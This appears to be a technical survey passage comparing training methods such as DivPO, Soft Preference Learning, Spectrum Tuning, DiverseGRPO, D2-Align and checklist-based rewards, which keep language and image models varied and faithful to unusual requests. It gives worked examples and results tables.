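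Suppose a novelist wants ten different story ideas, and her model gives one idea 91% of the time and each of nine others 1% of the time. Ten separate requests would produce about 1.9 different ideas on average. A single request for ten different ideas might produce nearly all of them, and a probability threshold might add some stranger ones. A few weak ideas do little harm because she can discard them. If she wanted ten varied pictures instead, she could write ten different prompts, limit guidance to the middle steps or spread out the starting noise.

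Suppose an art director wants one underexposed, blurred portrait of an angry man. He cares about the success rate for that request, however varied the default outputs are. To have a better than 95% chance of at least one good picture, he needs two attempts if the success rate is 85%, 14 if it is 20%, and 59 if it is 5%.

Reducing guidance would help the novelist get varied pictures, but it could make his task much harder. He should keep guidance on, and perhaps raise it, as long as the prompt clearly makes anger more likely.

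He can also choose the starting noise to suit his prompt. Lee and colleagues describe InitNO, which adjusts the noise so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Li and colleagues cite a method by Samuel and colleagues for finding noise that produces rare concepts. Either suits him better than DivIn or DetNO, which optimise for variety.

If he generates many pictures and sorts them automatically, the choice of scorer matters too. HPSv3 gives attractive pictures higher scores, so it could rank the portrait he wants at the bottom. BLIP would be safer.

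More attempts won't help if the success rate is close to zero, as it was for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and "a brown orange".

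## Training methods that keep unusual outputs available

Changing the prompt or the sampling settings helps one user at a time, and does very little when a model almost never complies with a request. Developers can instead change the training examples, the objective, the mix of outputs that training aims for, or the reward. Most of these methods are meant to keep models from defaulting to typical outputs. Rewards that check each output against its prompt are the main method meant to keep models from overriding unusual requests.

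### Choosing different training examples

Preference tuning often pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring response is also the model's usual one, training makes it even more common. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has five steps:

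1. Sample a pool of responses to each prompt from the model.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Put the responses that score close to the best one in a good set, and those that score close to the worst one in a bad set. A setting called $\rho$ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
4. Take the rarest response in the good set as the chosen one and the commonest in the bad set as the rejected one.
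5. Train on these pairs with DPO.

Rarity can be measured by an output's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by a judge model. Suppose a model writes these six stories about a doctor, with scores from 0.10 to 0.90. If $\rho$ is 25%, the good set covers the top quarter of that range, starting at 0.70, and the bad set covers the bottom quarter, ending at 0.30.

| Story | Reward | How often the model writes it | Set |
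|---|---|---|---|
| She saves a stranger | 0.90 | 40% | Good |
| She saves her father | 0.85 | 25% | Good |
| She turns out to be the patient | 0.80 | 2% | Good |
| A rambling rescue | 0.25 | 20% | Bad |
| A confused dream | 0.20 | 3% | Bad |
| Gibberish | 0.10 | 1% | Bad |

Ordinary DPO would train the model to favour the story about the stranger over the gibberish, which makes the most common story even more common. DivPO trains the model to favour the story about the patient over the rambling rescue story, so a rare good story becomes more likely and a common bad one becomes less likely.

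In the first experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a single prompt to ask for a random person's first name, birthplace and job in a fixed format. They drew 10,000 answers from each model. "Online" in the table means the model kept generating new responses during training. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Answers in the correct format | Distinct first names per correct answer | Distinct first names |
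|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 46% | 30% | about 1,390 |
| Online DPO | 100% | 12% | about 1,160 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 52% | about 5,190 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.6% | about 255 |

The percentages exaggerate the harm from ordinary DPO because the original model gave fewer than half as many correct answers as the DPO model, and a smaller sample contains a lower share of repeats. The count of distinct names fell by only about a sixth. DivPO's gain is large by either measure, but this experiment used the same prompt for training and testing.

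Another experiment used 1,000 new story titles and asked for five words that could appear in each story. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's answers contained 75% more distinct words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6% lower. The gain shrank to about 15% when the original Llama model wrote full stories from those words. Sixteen stories per title contained 814 distinct words with DivPO's keywords and 708 with DPO's. Stories with more distinct words may still have similar plots.

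DivPO can promote only responses that appear in its pool. In this experiment the pool held 100 responses, so an output with a probability of 0.01% had a 1% chance of appearing.

DivPO also does not protect against a reward model that misranks responses to unusual requests. Suppose a prompt asks for an unhappy ending, the model complies 80% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores happy endings higher. The happy stories are then rare and high-scoring, so DivPO would prefer them and reject the unhappy ones that the prompt asked for.

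#### Fine-tuning towards the target from either side

Plain supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety if its examples are varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, or by their average similarity. The collision ratio is the model's value divided by the target data's. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the target, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than the target.

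With enough data, fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys brought their median ratios close to the target of 1 on every survey. Three of the four had started between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the low and the high ones towards 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the variety can be off. If $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ are the collision probabilities of the target and the model, then

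$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model that fits the target well therefore can't be badly collapsed, but the guarantee is loose. If the target has ten equally common answers and the divergence is 0.01, the formula guarantees only five effective answers, although the model would have more than nine.

This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which fine-tuning on answers from two similar teacher models narrowed the outputs and later training on broader data partly widened them. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its examples. A collision ratio of 1 is weak evidence about rare outputs, because an answer with a probability of 1% contributes only 0.0001 to the collision probability, so losing it barely changes the ratio. A model could also reach a ratio of 1 while giving answers the wrong probabilities, for example by reversing a 60–40 split.

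### Changing the objective

Soft Preference Learning, the method introduced in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gives the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the KL penalty separate weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \alpha\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) \;+\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term rewards outputs that were likely under the starting model. To find the best distribution, add a multiplier $\mu$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each output to zero:

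$$r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \alpha\log\pi(y) - \alpha - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers the standard optimum. A larger $\alpha$ makes reward gaps matter less without increasing the starting model's influence. The table shows what happens to two answers that start out equally likely when 80% of raters prefer one of them.

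| α | Majority answer | Minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard tuning at β = 0.1) | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the model reproduces the raters' split. Separating the weights also reduces the influence of lopsided starting odds. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer A but the starting model produces B 99 times as often as A, standard tuning at $\beta = 1$ leaves A at 1.5%. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, A rises to 49%.

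The optimum is the standard tuned distribution with the probability of each complete text raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. This works like a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ applied to complete texts instead of single tokens. The ranking of texts stays the same, so a nonsense text that was less likely than a good one remains less likely.

Raising $\alpha$ relative to $\beta$ still makes nonsense more likely. At $\alpha = 10\beta$, a text that was a billion times less likely than a good one becomes only about eight times less likely, and there are far more nonsense texts than good ones. Slocum and colleagues report that quality fell at high settings, but outputs never became mostly nonsensical, even with $\alpha$ at eleven times $\beta$. This is probably because training stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

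Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat preferences and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They scored the trade-off between quality and variety using nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried on six.

Standard DPO did best on easy and medium school maths questions. On the hardest ones, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result from 128.

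None of these experiments used explicit unusual requests. The method works like a temperature and weakens the effect of the reward model's scores whether they are right or wrong, so it should also move the chance of compliance towards 50%. With one faithful and one unfaithful text to choose from, setting $\alpha = 2\beta$ raises compliance in a model that rarely complies but lowers it from 99% to 90% in one that nearly always does.

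#### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each answer by that answer's frequency in the group of samples, which cancels the advantage that common answers have in reinforcement learning. If one correct answer appears 12 times in a group of 16 and another appears twice, each copy of the first gets a reward of about 1.3 and each copy of the second gets 8, so the total for each answer is 16. They set a minimum frequency to keep the rewards for very rare answers from becoming too large.

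In the simplified theory, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its reward. The researchers tested the method on three kinds of puzzle with many correct solutions and measured the share of solutions the model found. That share rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% for logical formulas. In molecule design, the method found 1,580 different high-scoring molecules under a fixed budget, compared with 418 for an established method.

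The method needs answers that repeat exactly, or a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, so it suits puzzles and molecules better than stories. Making probability proportional to reward can also make mediocre answers too common. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have a reward of 0.5 each, the model would give the excellent one only about 2% of the time.

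### Training towards a chosen mix

Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduce alongside their steering tests, trains a model on many outputs from the same source. The source might be one person's survey answers, a collection of poems in one form or repeated draws of a random number. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a source and write out its description, leaving the description out 20% of the time.
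2. Add the source's examples in random order, each with its question if it has one.
3. Train the model to predict each output from everything before it, with no training on the description or the questions. If there is no description, skip the first output too.

The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit. For later outputs, it does best by adapting to the earlier examples. Training therefore targets both varied outputs by default and steerability.

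The researchers trained the three base models from their steering tests for one pass over the data. The table gives averages over the three models. Yield is measured from 100 draws, and the last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from known answer distributions.

| Model | Yield, description only | Yield, description and three examples | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
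| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

The training in the last row started from models that had already lost variety. It made their outputs much more varied, nearly matching those of the models trained from the base, so ordinary instruction tuning hadn't permanently removed the variety.

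Spectrum Tuning also recovered the ability to adapt to a person's examples. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, its accuracy matched the base model's in ten comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two. Gemma's average loss on the World Values Survey was 1.36 with Spectrum Tuning, compared with 1.50 for the base model and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned model.

Models tuned with this method were worse at following precise instructions and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Their scores on standard ability tests stayed close to those of base models and below those of instruction-tuned models. A user who wants one specific unusual output could find this a poor trade-off.

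#### Holding perspectives near a target

Dierking and colleagues propose a method that lets a developer choose how often each perspective should appear. It maximises the usual preference-tuning objective under an extra constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon$$

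Here $p_\pi$ is the mix of perspectives in the model's responses, $q$ is the chosen mix and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference. They prove that when the constraint has an effect, the best mix lies between $q$ and the mix that ordinary tuning would produce:

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}$$

The weight $w$ rises to 1 as $\varepsilon$ falls to zero. Suppose ordinary tuning would give 98% individualist answers and 2% collectivist ones, and the developer wants an even split. The collectivist share is then about 13% at $w = 0.5$ and 40% at $w = 0.9$.

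The constraint changes only how often each perspective appears. Within each perspective, the distribution of answers is the same as ordinary tuning would produce, so the model could still alternate between one stock individualist answer and one stock collectivist answer.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one judge model to find the prompts where a value is at stake and another to rate the stance of each response. Estimating the mix of stances for each prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings over all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half of the prompts and the other side on the rest.

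The evaluation is preliminary. In two experiments with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, training rewarded one side of one value while holding the answers on another value near a target. The model's default answers on the first value narrowed as intended, and those on the second moved closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### Protecting variety in image models

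Reward tuning of image models has become a large field, with more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its extensions since mid-2025 (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). Two methods from late 2025 tackle the loss of variety in different ways.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, add a bonus for unusual pictures. Training generates $N$ pictures for a prompt and groups them by how similar they would look to a person. A picture in a group of $n_k$ then earns

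$$R_i = Q_i + w\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

where $Q_i$ is its ordinary reward and $w$ sets the size of the bonus. If 16 pictures form groups of twelve, three and one, the square roots are 1.2, 2.3 and 4.

DiverseGRPO also changes the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original model during training. About two thirds of the variety among finished pictures depends on the first third of the denoising steps. The standard penalty is weakest in those steps because it is divided by the amount of noise, which is largest at the start. DiverseGRPO removes that division and applies the penalty only to the first few steps, so training can still improve quality in the later ones.

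The table compares it with Flow-GRPO. Variety is the average perceptual distance between pictures, and the CLIP score measures prompt match.

| Model and reward | Variety: Flow-GRPO | Variety: DiverseGRPO | CLIP: Flow-GRPO | CLIP: DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.328 | 0.334 |
| Flux Dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.334 |

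Variety rose by 14% to 19%, and outputs matched their prompts slightly better. However, the Flow-GRPO models were trained without a KL penalty because it slowed their improvement in quality, so some of the gain may come from having any penalty at all.

The bonus rewards pictures that are rare within the batch, whether or not they match the prompt. If a user asks for an angry man and eleven of twelve pictures show one, but the twelfth shows a smiling man, the smiling picture gets the larger bonus. Only the ordinary reward can counteract this, and HPSv3 is particularly bad at this because it tends to give cheerful faces higher scores.

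#### Correcting the reward's taste

Chen and colleagues' D2-Align adjusts the reward model instead of adding a bonus. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 gave high scores to glossy pictures and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered those scores. Finding the right word for each bias would be slow, so they learn a correction vector $b$ that shifts the prompt's embedding $e$ inside the reward model.

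With the image model frozen, they first train $b$ so that its pictures score highly. They then fix $b$ and tune the image model on the corrected reward. The corrected embedding is

$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \frac{e \pm b}{\lVert e \pm b\rVert}$$

with $\omega = 1.5$. Because $b$ is trained on pictures from the frozen model, the correction probably makes the reward more favourable to the kinds of picture that model already draws.

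The table shows two of the DivGenBench variety measures, together with the uncorrected reward and the GenEval score.

| Model | Style coverage | Tonal variety | Reward score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 66% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 52% |
| D2-Align | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 64% |
| D2-Align with CLIP added to the reward | 0.247 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 66% |

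Flow-GRPO's GenEval score fell by about 15 points, so tuning on this reward damaged prompt-following as well as variety. The GenEval score of DanceGRPO, the other method that raised the reward strongly, also fell to 52%. D2-Align raised the reward while avoiding most of that damage.

DivGenBench prompts specify a style or tone, so these results are relevant to whether a prompt can override a model's usual look. When asked for "low key" or black-and-white pictures, the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO models tended to return their usual look, while D2-Align followed the prompt in the examples shown. But the benchmark scores how much the pictures differ from one another, so it doesn't give a success rate for each request.

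### Rewards that check the request

A reward can also measure directly whether a picture contains what the user asked for. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combine four signals:

- **Preference.** A reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures from two models. They also tried PickScore in this role.
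- **Faithfulness.** A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A judge model answers them for each picture, and the score is the share answered "yes".
- **Constraints.** Another checklist covers unwanted additions, such as clutter in a minimalist picture. It applies only if a classifier decides that the user wants strict adherence. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves the model free to add flowers.
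- **Vetoes.** Detectors look for known ways of exploiting the preference reward. If a detector finds one, the picture loses any positive preference reward, but avoiding the fault earns nothing extra.

They put the first three scores on a common scale and add them with equal weights. If $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest, the total is

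$$R = \big(z_{\mathrm{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\mathrm{pref}}, 0)\big) + z_{\mathrm{faith}} + g\,z_{\mathrm{constr}}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a storybook illustration and leaves other choices open. A photorealistic picture scores 1.5 for preference and −0.5 for faithfulness, while an illustration scores −0.2 and 0.6. The photorealistic picture would win by 1.0 to 0.4, but the veto lowers its total to −0.5, so the illustration wins.

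After training with the first three signals, Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures that had lost to the original model's. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt explicitly asked for another style. The drift is an override, and the faithfulness checklist had not been enough to prevent it, so they added the vetoes.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred each tuned version of FLUX.2-dev to the original on 1,000 prompts from real users.

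| Reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 37% |
| Preference only | 51% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 59% |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 60% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64% |
| The same, with vetoes added | 63% |
| Average of the weights of the last two models | 66% |

Training for faithfulness alone washed out detail, and training for preference alone led to missing objects and needless decoration. Limiting the constraints to strict prompts helped more than introducing them did. The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but the averaged model did better than either of the two models it was made from. Rewarding pictures for passing the fault detectors, instead of using vetoes, gave a win rate of only 53%.

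A second judge model gave the averaged model a lower win rate, 57%. In blind votes by people on the Arena leaderboard, the model's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. That 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The rating of another model, Ideogram 4, rose by about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on the new rating.

This is direct evidence that a better reward improves how people judge the results, but weaker evidence about unusual requests. The prompts came from ordinary use, and the researchers removed those about obscure named subjects. The win rate also combines style, composition and faithfulness, so it doesn't show how often the model followed a request for an unpopular style. The researchers ran each experiment only once and didn't measure variety.

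### Tests of unusual requests

The table lists the problem each method addresses and the closest it has come to a test with explicit unusual requests.

| Method | Problem addressed | Evidence on explicit unusual requests |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Default collapse | None; open prompts only |
| Fine-tuning on varied data | Defaults that are too narrow or too broad | None; surveys and programming problems |
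| Soft Preference Learning | Amplified majorities | None; chat, maths and multiple choice |
| Dividing reward by frequency | Collapse onto one of several good answers | None; puzzles and molecules |
| Spectrum Tuning | Default collapse and weak steering | Adapts to individuals' examples; weak on precise instructions |
| Stance-distribution matching | Too few perspectives by default | None; default answers only |
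| DiverseGRPO | Default collapse | None; general prompts |
| D2-Align | Narrow taste in the reward | Prompts name styles and tones, but the scores measure variety |
| Preference with checklists and vetoes | Overrides and unwanted additions | Real users' prompts, not chosen for being unusual |

None of these methods has published success rates for matched typical and atypical requests before and after training. The most direct evidence that training can fix overrides comes from two experiments described earlier. Recognition training restored steering towards the side that one-sided training had suppressed. In the work on false documents, the gap between agreeing and contradicting documents halved when the DPO pairs always marked the faithful summary as preferred.

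### Quality, computing and control

The loss in quality depends on how hard a developer pushes for variety. Raising DivPO's $\rho$ from 10% to 50% increased the number of distinct words in the full stories from 737 to 921 but lowered the average reward from 0.163 to 0.153. Soft Preference Learning makes single attempts less accurate but repeated attempts more useful. Spectrum Tuning reduces everyday usefulness the most, because the model loses some of what instruction tuning had added.

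Soft Preference Learning needs almost no extra computation, since its DPO version only replaces one constant with two. Dividing rewards by frequency also adds little computation. DivPO requires generating and scoring a large pool of responses for every prompt, 100 in the keyword experiment. D2-Align needs about 2,000 steps to learn its correction, but the tuning that follows is faster than with the methods it was compared against.

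The checklist method is the most demanding. Each training step generated 1,152 pictures and, with 18 questions per prompt, required about 21,000 checklist answers from a 27-billion-parameter judge. A smaller version may be enough for some purposes. With 1,000 training prompts instead of 10,000 and the public PickScore model, the averaged model won 62% of comparisons, against 63% with the full set.

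The methods also give developers different kinds of control. In Soft Preference Learning, one ratio sets the overall variety, but the developer can't choose which outputs become more likely. Stance-distribution matching lets the developer set the share of each perspective, as long as someone can justify the target shares and a judge can recognise the perspectives. A checklist applies to a single request, so it can require an underexposed, blurred portrait for one user without darkening everyone else's.
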